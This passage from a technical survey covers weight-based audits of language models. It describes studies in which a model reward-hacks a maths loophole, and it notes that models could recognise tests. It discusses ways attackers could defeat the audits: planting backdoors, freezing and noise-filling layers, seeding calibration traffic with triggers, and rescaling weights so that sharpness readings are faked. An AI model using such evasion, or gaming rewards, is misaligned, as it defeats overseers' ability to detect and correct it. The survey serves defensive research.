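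$$z_k = \frac{\|\Delta W x_k\| - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

and each token keeps its highest value across the early layers. Five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model are enough, and they need not share the suspect's task. This is a much lighter requirement than a labelled population of backdoored models. On three backdoors where Khilar tried both versions, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

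An attacker can move the trace without knowing the formula. When Khilar froze the first six layers during poisoning, the trace appeared in slightly later layers and the method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models. When Khilar froze the first thirteen layers and filled them with random noise of a plausible size, the method failed on all eight models, and every backdoor still worked. Scanning more layers did not help, because noisy scores from uninformative layers outweighed the scores from informative ones. Choosing layers by how far the suspect model's weights had moved did not help either, since an attacker can train the untouched layers on clean data until their movement looks normal.

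The trace is also separate from the backdoor. Khilar restored every scanned matrix to its base-model value, which erases the trace, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In another model the backdoor had stopped working, yet the trigger still ranked first. The backdoor doesn't depend on the weights that reveal it, which helps explain why an attacker can penalise the statistic during training without weakening the backdoor. These results all come from one artificial task and from models with at most half a billion parameters.

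### Monitors that take their directions from weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the left singular vectors instead. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decompose the difference for the two matrices in each layer whose outputs go directly into the activations that later layers receive. They keep the 20 strongest left singular vectors from each, which gives 40 directions per layer. As the model processes ordinary traffic, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and tracks the lowest and highest values. It flags any input that produces a value outside this range, and widens the range to include that value.

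The false positive rate falls as traffic accumulates. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the $n$-th one sets a new high on a given direction with probability about $1/n$ and a new low with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% after roughly 256,000 inputs.

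Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on chat models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts before the model had written anything. In the ninth, a fine-tuned model with several triggers, it flagged only 27%, rising to 67% once the model had answered. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs in every set-up. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weaker result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the traffic used to calibrate the monitor's normal range. The monitor did much better with other trigger words. This suggests that anyone who could add a trigger to the calibration traffic could prevent the monitor from detecting it.

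Weights can give a monitor information that activations alone would not. In one model, Zhong and Raghunathan looked for a backdoor using principal components of the activations. These separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered examples, but not when it included only 10. A direction taken from the weight difference separated them without any triggered examples, which is an advantage because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples.

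However, the monitor lacks the main protection of a weight statistic because its reading, the cosine similarity between $h(x; w)$ and $u_i$, depends on the input $x$. It is in effect an activation probe whose direction comes from the weights, and a model that recognises a test could in principle shift its activations along $u_i$, as it could with a trained probe. That might be harder here, because $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most, and the new behaviour may depend on it. The experiments do not show whether it is harder, because they used standard backdoors rather than ones designed to evade this monitor.

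Some other methods called "weight analysis" also involve running the model on inputs. A TrojAI team at SRI International gave its classifier weight gradients instead of weights, computing them by running each model on candidate triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.90 in one image-classification round. That gain came from the choice of inputs. In the object-detection round where the linear classifier had failed, the gradient method had an AUROC of 0.51, possibly because the inputs did not set off the triggers.

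Zhong and Raghunathan also use inputs to find out what a direction means. They ran a million conversations through each of three widely used open models, collected those with the most extreme readings on each direction, and had another language model summarise them. For Alibaba's Qwen model, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, half of Qwen's answers contained one, compared with 26% of OLMo's and 6% of Llama's. In this case, a separate test confirmed the behaviour that the weight difference had suggested.

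The absence of a direction is harder to interpret. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much, though the method may also have missed a change. They acknowledge that this kind of audit cannot reveal a backdoor if no conversation in the collection contains its trigger.

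### Changes of direction during reinforcement learning

A developer who monitors its own training run is more likely to encounter reward hacking than a backdoor, which involves an attacker and a trigger. In reward hacking, a model earns reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with an exploitable loophole in the prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward rose to about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, which they measured with the loophole removed, peaked at about 0.5 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. The model learned to exploit the loophole because doing so earned reward, without being trained on examples of hacking.

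Let $\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$ be the total change in a weight matrix from the start of training to step $t$. Deng and colleagues took the strongest left singular vector of this change at steps 20 and 80 and computed the cosine similarity between the two. A value near 1 means training kept changing the layer's output in the same direction. In a run without hacking, the similarity averaged around 0.8 across most types of matrix. In the hacking run it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. Comparing the five strongest vectors gave the same pattern.

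The model learned the loophole between the two checkpoints, so the timing fits. But the change of direction is weak evidence that the loophole caused it, because a model that moved on to a harder kind of problem might show one too. The study is a preliminary workshop paper on one small model, so it can't show how much the direction varies among healthy runs. A developer would need to know that before treating a similarity of 0.6 as an alarm.

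Deng and colleagues then used the finding to control training. They took the strongest output directions from a short period of clean supervised training and removed the part of every later gradient that lay outside them. With five directions, the true reward after two passes was 0.53 instead of zero. The same method could also be used to control the measurement. If the trainer allows only one direction, the strongest left singular vector can barely turn, so a steady reading no longer shows that the model is learning the intended task. The runs with five or ten directions stayed free of hacking only until about step 200, which suggests that a model can eventually learn the loophole within the allowed directions.

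### What a stored checkpoint protects

The linear classifier, the trigger statistic and the drift measure all work without running the model, so the model can affect them only by influencing its own training. People who control training have much more effective methods, such as adding penalties, freezing layers and reordering units. In some networks, they can also rescale one layer and compensate in the next, which changes the norms but not the outputs.

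Stored checkpoints add a separate protection because further training doesn't alter the saved copy of $W_1$. Training may give a later version of the model far more information about how its developer tests it, but that version can't use the information to change the saved copy unless it has access to the storage. A developer can detect tampering by recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and keeping it out of the model's reach.

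A probe on the stored checkpoint has the same protection as a weight measurement. For a given input $x$, the activation $h(x; w_1)$ depends only on $x$ and the saved weights, so a later model cannot change it. The developer can also run probes and inputs devised after the checkpoint was saved. Because awareness of testing can rise steeply during a training run, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early checkpoint may be a better subject for a probe than the finished model. The remaining difference is that a saved model that already recognises a test can still react to the probe's inputs.

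The protection also covers only the earlier, archived checkpoint. The weight difference $\Delta W$ depends on the later checkpoint $W_2$ as well, so anything that changes $W_2$, whether an attacker's penalty or the model's own influence on its training, changes $\Delta W$ by the same amount.

### The need for examples and clean references

A weight classifier resists manipulation by the running model, but it has to be trained on labelled models. An activation probe for deception needs only labelled answers, though these are also hard to get. Huster and colleagues estimate that their classifier generally needs about 50 labelled models for each architecture. In a round that supplied about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, many of the classifiers did poorly, and adding the much larger test set to the training data raised the average AUROC only to 0.77. Evaluators can make enough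 labelled models for backdoors because they can plant as many backdoors as they like. But nobody has 50 large models with a known history of deceptive alignment, and a classifier trained on planted substitutes would face the same problem as in round 13, where the faults in the test models differed from those in the training models.

The methods based on differences need less, but each needs a trustworthy reference. Khilar's method needs clean fine-tunes made in a similar way. Before Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight change, the statistic wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Deng and colleagues' method needs a run known to be free of hacking. Zhong and Raghunathan's method needs the base model. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models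 and close to chance for others.

Subtraction removes whatever the two checkpoints have in common. This helps an auditor who is looking for a backdoor that someone added to a public model. But a goal that emerged gradually in a developer's own training run may already be present in the earlier checkpoint, in which case $\Delta W$ omits the part of it that did not change.

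## Hessian spectra and the effect of rescaling weights

Developers can measure the loss landscape of a single checkpoint without subtracting a trusted reference. If a goal formed early in training, they can still measure its contribution to the loss in a later checkpoint. The simplest measurements describe how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Developers can estimate this curvature even for fairly large models, but anyone who can edit the weights can change it drastically while the model behaves exactly as before.

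### Curvature around the trained weights

The Hessian $H$ has one row and one column for every weight. Its entries are the second derivatives of the loss:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i \, \partial w_j}$$

Each entry records how much the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ increases. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so for a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the Hessian determines how much the loss rises:

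$$L(w + \delta) \approx L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along its eigenvector. A step of length 0.1 along an eigenvector raises the loss by 0.01 if the eigenvalue is 2, and by 0.5 if it is 100. If the eigenvalue is zero, the step doesn't change the loss, to this approximation.

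The Hessian spectrum is the full list of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Researchers usually reduce it to one number, either the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ or the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. Both are called "sharpness". A third definition of sharpness takes the largest rise in loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of the trained weights and divides it by $1 + L(w)$. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) shows that for small $\epsilon$ this is roughly $\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2 / 2(1 + L(w))$, so it contains much the same information as the largest eigenvalue.

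### Estimating curvature without the matrix

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 23 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 500 trillion entries. Nobody computes them all. Instead, researchers compute the product of $H$ with a chosen vector $v$, by taking the gradient, forming its dot product with $v$, and differentiating again:

$$Hv = \nabla_w \big( \nabla_w L \cdot v \big)$$

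According to *Hessian Surgery* (2026), computing a Hessian-vector product takes two backward passes through the network and about as much memory as one gradient. For ResNet-50 and 128 images, one product took about five seconds on an Apple processor.

These products are enough to estimate the eigenvalues. Multiplying a random vector by $H$ again and again stretches it most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Lanczos iteration builds a small set of perpendicular vectors from the successive products and solves a much smaller eigenvalue problem within that set. To estimate the trace, researchers fill a vector $v$ with random entries of $+1$ and $-1$ and use

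$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[ v^{\top} H v \big]$$

This works because $v_i v_j$ averages to zero when $i$ and $j$ differ, which leaves only the diagonal entries. *PyHessian* (2019) combines Lanczos iteration with random vectors to estimate the distribution of all the eigenvalues.

Hessian spectra are harder to measure in language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fast attention code in modern training systems often lacks second derivatives, and that eigenvalue solvers can need hundreds of iterations and still fail to converge. Most earlier studies therefore used networks with around 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues instead measure critical sharpness, defined as $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest step size at which the next training update would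 increase the loss. Finding $\eta_c$ usually takes five or six forward passes, and they applied the method to OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It can't exceed $\lambda_{\max}$, and it gives almost no weight to curvature in directions where the current gradient is close to zero. If a hidden behaviour affected the curvature only in those directions, critical sharpness would probably not detect it.

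Kalra and colleagues also describe how the learning rate, the step size $\eta$ in training, controls sharpness. Gradient descent overshoots along any direction whose curvature exceeds about $2/\eta$. Under a constant learning rate, sharpness tends to rise to this threshold and then stay near it. In their language-model runs, which used an optimiser with a different threshold, sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. A developer would therefore see sharpness rise between a mid-run checkpoint and the final one even if the model had learned nothing unusual in between. Whoever sets the schedule can change the measured sharpness without changing the training data or editing the finished weights.

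### Rescaling without changing the function

Dinh and colleagues challenged the idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data. Their argument concerns networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights coming into such a unit by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$ too. Dividing the unit's outgoing weights by $\alpha$ cancels this exactly, so the network gives the same output for every input even though its weights have changed.

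For two layers with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, this rescaling changes the Hessian to

$$H(\alpha w_1, \alpha^{-1} w_2) = D\, H(w_1, w_2)\, D, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1} I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I \end{pmatrix}$$

Rescaling divides the curvature with respect to the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the curvature with respect to the second by $\alpha^2$. Dinh and colleagues prove that, at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. The same holds for the trace, and in deeper networks rescaling can inflate many eigenvalues at once.

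A network with two weights is enough to see this. Suppose the output is $uv$ and the correct output is 1, so that

$$L(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 2uv - 1 \\ 2uv - 1 & u^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every point on the curve $uv = 1$ has zero loss. On that curve the off-diagonal entries equal 1 and the determinant is $u^2v^2 - 1 = 0$, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is $u^2 + v^2$. At $(1, 1)$ the nonzero eigenvalue is 2. At $(10, 0.1)$ it is 100.01. The product $uv$ is 1 at both points, so the two networks compute the same function, but one appears fifty times sharper. Adding 0.1 to $v$ raises the loss to 0.005 at the first point and to 0.5 at the second. (The LLC is the same at both.)

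*Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) studies the scale vectors of large language models, which are small sets of weights that multiply other weights. Under a simplified quadratic loss, it derives a Hessian made of two-by-two blocks with the same form as the toy problem's Hessian above.

Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead of its curvature does not automatically remove the effect of rescaling. Dinh and colleagues show that the connected region of nearly constant loss around any minimum of a rectified network has infinite volume because it extends indefinitely along the rescaling directions, so every minimum is equally flat by this measure.

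### Who can use rescaling

A person who can edit the weights can rescale them in seconds, with no training data and no loss of performance. Behavioural tests cannot detect the edit because no output changes. In the two-weight example, the editor has much more freedom to raise sharpness than to lower it, because $u^2 + v^2$ has no upper limit on the curve $uv = 1$ but never falls below 2. Someone who wanted a sharp model to pass as flat could only remove an existing imbalance between layers. Some other designs, such as weight normalisation, have no such lower limit. Weight normalisation stores the length of a weight vector separately from its direction, so the length of the stored direction vector has no effect on the output. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling that vector can make the minimum look arbitrarily sharp or flat.

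The example does not show that a running model can do the same, because moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ requires changing the weights. Influence over training does not obviously help either. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that when a smooth change to the weights leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component along that change. In the example, the gradient is $(v r, u r)$ with $r = uv - 1$, the rescaling direction is $(u, -v)$, and their dot product is $uvr - uvr = 0$. The dot product is zero for any correct output, not only 1, so a model that influenced its own training data could not make the gradient point along the curve. The paper also includes a numerical check on a small attention model, for a symmetry that rotates weights instead of rescaling them. The fraction of the gradient along the symmetry was $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, compared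 with 0.35 when random numbers replaced the gradient.

The theorem covers only the gradient, and optimisers do more than follow it. Many scale the step for each weight differently, which can turn the update towards the rescaling direction. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, tends to balance the layers. These effects depend mainly on settings that the developer chooses, and it is hard to see how a model could use them to produce a particular sharpness reading.

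Ordinary training can also undo a rescaling. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. By epoch 140 (140 passes through the data), it classified every training image correctly. At epoch 639 they rescaled it with $\alpha = 5.9$. Sharpness jumped, then quickly fell as training continued. The rescaling did not change the function, but the steep slopes around the new weights caused training to briefly move the network away from the zero-error solution before it returned to nearly the same function.

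The two-weight example suggests why. With a learning rate of 0.05, the threshold $2/\eta$ is 40, well below the curvature of 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, so a small error grows about fourfold with each step. Each step also multiplies the imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 r^2$, so a large error $r$ moves the weights back towards balance, where the curvature is lower. To make the inflated reading last, an editor would have to rescale after the final training step. An auditor who suspected an edit could train a copy briefly and remeasure it, although this would also change whatever else was in the weights.

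In Zhang and colleagues' run, sharpness also changed without an edit. It kept falling between epoch 140 and the rescaling, although the network's classifications did not change. The network was becoming more confident in answers it already got right, which lowers the loss and flattens the surface.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

Researchers have responded by multiplying curvature by the size of the weights, so that the two changes cancel. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, use an adaptive Hessian:

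$$H_{\text{ad}} = \operatorname{diag}(|w|)\; H\; \operatorname{diag}(|w|)$$

The adaptive Hessian measures how the loss responds when each weight changes by a given percentage rather than a given amount. Everywhere on the curve $uv = 1$, including $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, each of its entries is 1, so its nonzero eigenvalue is 2. Some older measures correct for scale one layer at a time, multiplying each layer's eigenvalues by the squared norm of its weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that these measures still change when someone rescales individual units by different amounts.

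Attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words to draw on, adds another complication because its scores are dot products between two vectors. Someone can change the weights so that both vectors rotate together, which leaves the dot product unchanged. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers (the architecture of current language models) need more elaborate sharpness measures because of such extra symmetries.

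An example with four weights distinguishes the cases. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 - 2)^2$, where $a$ is one layer and $b$ is the next. The weights in all four rows of the table give zero loss and compute the same function. The first two measures in the table are the largest eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian and the adaptive Hessian. The layer-wise measure multiplies each layer's largest eigenvalue by that layer's squared norm, then sums the products.

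| Weights | Ordinary | Adaptive | Layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = b = (1, 1)$ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Whole layer rescaled: $a = (10, 10)$, $b = (0.1, 0.1)$ | 200.02 | 4 | 8 |
| One unit rescaled: $a = (10, 1)$, $b = (0.1, 1)$ | 102.01 | 4 | 204.02 |
| Both rotated by 45°: $a = b = (\sqrt{2}, 0)$ | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The adaptive Hessian withstands both kinds of rescaling, but a rotation doubles it while leaving the ordinary Hessian unchanged. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a measure can withstand rescaling and still change under other transformations that preserve the function. An editor who knew which measure an auditor planned to use could choose a transformation that changes it.

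A more general approach uses the Fisher information matrix $G$, which describes how quickly the model's predicted probabilities change as its weights move. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as $\operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}H)$. A smooth function-preserving change of weights transforms $G$ and $H$ in the same way, so the two transformations cancel and the sharpness does not change. But the proof requires $G$ to be invertible. Moving along a rescaling direction changes no prediction, so $G$ has a zero eigenvalue there, and the proof does not cover the rescalable networks that motivated the theory.

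In practice, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of $G$ and add a small constant $\lambda$ to avoid dividing by nearly zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. In the two-weight example, treating squared error as Gaussian noise and setting $\lambda = 0.01$, the estimate is 1.98 at $(1, 1)$ and 1.50 at $(10, 0.1)$. This difference is far smaller than the one between 2 and 100.01, but an editor could still change the estimate by rescaling the weights.

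The size of the perturbation matters as well. Besides the Hessian itself, Cheng and colleagues measured how much the loss rises when every weight changes by a random percentage of typical size $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\, \frac{L(w + \sigma |w| \odot \delta) - L(w)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. As $\sigma$ shrinks, this approaches half the trace of the adaptive Hessian. Cheng and colleagues tested how well sharpness, paired with a measure of complexity, accounted for the gap between training loss and test loss across many networks. Larger perturbations often worked substantially better, and the choice of $\sigma$ typically mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. An auditor should therefore fix $\sigma$ before looking at any results, because different values may rank the same checkpoints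 differently.

One of the complexity measures that Cheng and colleagues used is the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of reference inputs. No function-preserving change affects this measure, because it is calculated from the outputs alone. That makes it a behavioural measurement, so a model that recognised the reference inputs could in principle influence it.

### Sharpness and the complexity of the learned function

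If a measure is unaffected by rescaling but still changes between two checkpoints, the change may reflect something about the function. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, and moved the rings closer together in steps. With 100 random starts at each distance, every network classified all the training and test points correctly. But sharpness rose as the gap narrowed, on two measures designed to be unaffected by layer rescaling. The networks that had to learn a tighter boundary ended up in sharper minima, even though they had not memorised anything.

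They then trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with and without common methods for improving performance on new data, including augmentation, which randomly rotates and crops the training images, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is intended to find flat minima. The table gives their averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10. The training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the gap they report between the two. A higher number means a sharper minimum on both sharpness measures, even though one is named "relative flatness".

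| Training method | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks did worst on new images, and the sharpest did best. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that the better networks learned more structured functions, but they did not separately measure the complexity of the image classifiers.

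Confidence could explain part of the pattern. The two sharpest networks are also the only ones that still misclassified some training images. Most image classifiers train on cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to the correct answers. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, cite earlier work showing that large weights and a very low cross-entropy can make a solution look deceptively flat. The plain network's low sharpness may therefore come from extreme confidence on images it has memorised. Confidence can't explain everything, because Mason-Williams and colleagues also fitted networks to simple mathematical functions and still found different sharpness levels when the final losses matched. But the hundredfold difference in the table is weak evidence that the networks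 differ that much in structure.

Chen and colleagues derive a narrower link between sharpness and the function. For a squared-error loss close to zero, the trace of the Hessian equals the average squared sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. The first layer multiplies its weights by the inputs, so sensitivity to those weights limits sensitivity to the inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\big\| \;\le\; \|W\| \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}}\; \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(H)}$$

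Here $f$ is the network's output, $W$ is its first weight matrix and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the inputs used to compute the loss. If a network has a small trace and modest first-layer weights, small changes in those inputs cannot change its output much. The inequality holds in only one direction, so a sharp network need not be sensitive. In an image classifier that Chen and colleagues trained at three learning rates, higher rates gave lower sharpness and lower sensitivity, so the learning rate changed the function as well as the measured sharpness.

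If sharpness doubles between two checkpoints of a language model, the model may have developed new internal structure, such as a procedure for recognising tests. It may also have learned finer distinctions in its ordinary task, or the developer may have lowered the learning rate or changed the data augmentation. A rescaling-invariant measure rules out simple rescaling, and comparing checkpoints with similar losses reduces the effect of confidence, but neither check distinguishes a harmful new function from a useful one. Sharpness could also stay level if the model replaced one structure with another of similar complexity. Mason-Williams and colleagues found no level of sharpness that was best across architectures and datasets, so there is no universal threshold. As with the drift measure for reinforcement learning, a developer would need to compare the model with trusted earlier runs that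 used the same architecture, data and training schedule.

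## How the local learning coefficient is defined and estimated

Sharpness depends on the width of the low-loss region around the trained weights, so rescaling can make a network look fifty times sharper. The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends only on how quickly that region shrinks as the loss tolerance falls, which rescaling does not change. Nobody can compute the LLC exactly for a realistic network, however, and the sampling method that estimates it is more sensitive to rescaling than the LLC itself.

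### Volume near a minimum

The rough formula $V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$ for the volume of low-loss weights leaves out a logarithmic factor. For the weights in a small ball around a minimum $w^*$, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the full form:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m = 1$ the logarithm drops out. Singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that the definition comes from, proves that such an exponent exists and that it is a rational number.

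With one weight, the volume is just the length of an interval around zero:

| Loss | Length of the low-loss interval | $\lambda$ | Curvature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\,\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 2 |
| $50\,w^2$ | $0.28\,\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 100 |
| $w^4$ | $2\,\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| Weight has no effect | Does not depend on $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same LLC even though their Hessians differ, and the last two have different LLCs even though their Hessians are the same. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of their contributions. A loss that is quadratic in all $d$ weights therefore has $\lambda = d/2$. Statisticians call a model regular if its loss always looks like this near the best fit. Neural networks are not regular, so their LLC can be far lower than $d/2$. The logarithm appears in cases such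 as $w_1^2 w_2^2$, where the low-loss region is a cross. Inside the square from $-1$ to $1$ its area is $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon})$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

The first two rows show why it can be misleading to describe a low LLC as a broad basin, as people often do. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) advise against this picture in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* because multiplying a quadratic loss by a constant greater than 1 makes the basin narrower without changing $\lambda$.

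A solution with a low LLC is "simple" only in the sense that the weights of one particular architecture don't have to be set precisely. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight whose output is $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 at the weight that gives $f_1$ and 1/16 at the weight that gives $f_2$, so the lookup table counts as the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues think the LLC may be less arbitrary for real neural networks, but they don't claim to have shown this. A developer therefore can't assume that a goal that is easy to describe will have a low LLC.

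### Why rescaling leaves the LLC unchanged

In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$, the low-loss region is a thin strip along the curve $uv = 1$. Its width is about

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}}$$

which is $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ at $(1, 1)$ and $0.28\sqrt{\epsilon}$ at $(10, 0.1)$. The strip is seven times narrower at the second point. But if $\epsilon$ falls by a factor of four, the width halves at both points, so $\lambda = 1/2$ at both.

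The general proof in Lau and colleagues' paper follows the same reasoning. Suppose a smooth, invertible change of the weights leaves the loss unchanged. Near $w^*$, it stretches or shrinks volumes by a factor between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so the new volume lies between $c_1 V(\epsilon)$ and $c_2 V(\epsilon)$. Constant factors do not change the exponent, so the LLC stays the same. The proof covers rotations as well as rescalings, so all four settings of the four-weight example have the same LLC of 1/2, including the rotated one that doubled the adaptive Hessian.

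The volume itself has no such protection at any fixed tolerance. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, trace the idea of measuring complexity by volume to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. The measure is

$$-\log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon)}{\operatorname{Vol}(B)}$$

the number of bits needed to pick out the low-loss weights within a region $B$. In these terms, the LLC is the number of extra bits needed each time the tolerance halves. If $B$ is a small circle of the same size around each point, moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ adds $\log_2 7.07$, or about 2.8 bits. A network with a thousand such pairs, all edited in the same way, would need about 2,800 more bits while computing the same function. A local volume estimate keeps information that the LLC throws away, such as the difference between $w^2$ and $50w^2$, but an editor can change that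 information for free.

### From volumes to an average loss

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from the average loss at weights sampled near $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $L_n$ is the average loss on them, and $\beta$ is a setting called the inverse temperature. The sampler draws each $w$ with probability proportional to

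$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Big)$$

so it favours weights that have low loss and lie close to $w^*$. The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favours closeness.

A short calculation shows why an average loss can reveal an exponent. Ignore $\gamma$ and suppose that $V(\epsilon) = c\,\epsilon^\lambda$. The volume of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by about $\ell$ is then proportional to $\ell^{\lambda - 1}$, and the sampler weights them by $e^{-n\beta \ell}$. The average excess loss is

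$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \ell \cdot \ell^{\lambda-1} e^{-n\beta\ell}\, d\ell}{\int_0^\infty \ell^{\lambda-1} e^{-n\beta\ell}\, d\ell} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}$$

and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. For $w^2$ the average excess loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, and for $w^4$ it is $1/(4n\beta)$.

### The sampling algorithm

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise and a pull towards the starting point. One run, called a chain, works as follows:

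1. Start at the trained weights, $w = w^*$.
2. Draw a random batch $B$ of the data and record the loss $L_B(w)$.
3. Update the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{s}{2}\Big(-n\beta\, \nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big) + \text{noise}$$

where $s$ is the step size and the noise on each weight is Gaussian with variance $s$.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the length of the chain. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract $L_n(w^*)$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

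Researchers usually run several chains and average them. Each step costs about as much as a training step.

**Inverse temperature.** A higher $\beta$ keeps the samples at lower losses. The theoretically recommended value is $\beta = 1/\log n$. Hoogland and colleagues found that with large datasets this requires very small steps, and the gradient eventually outweighs the noise, so they replaced $n\beta$ with $m/\log m$, where $m$ is the batch size. For a batch of 100 this is about 22. The choice affects which features of the landscape influence the estimate, because the true LLC is defined in the limit of tiny tolerances, while the samples have losses about $\lambda/n\beta$ above the minimum. For example, the loss $w^4 + 0.001w^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2$ because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. At $n\beta = 100$, the samples lie too far out for that term to matter, and the estimate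 is 0.25.

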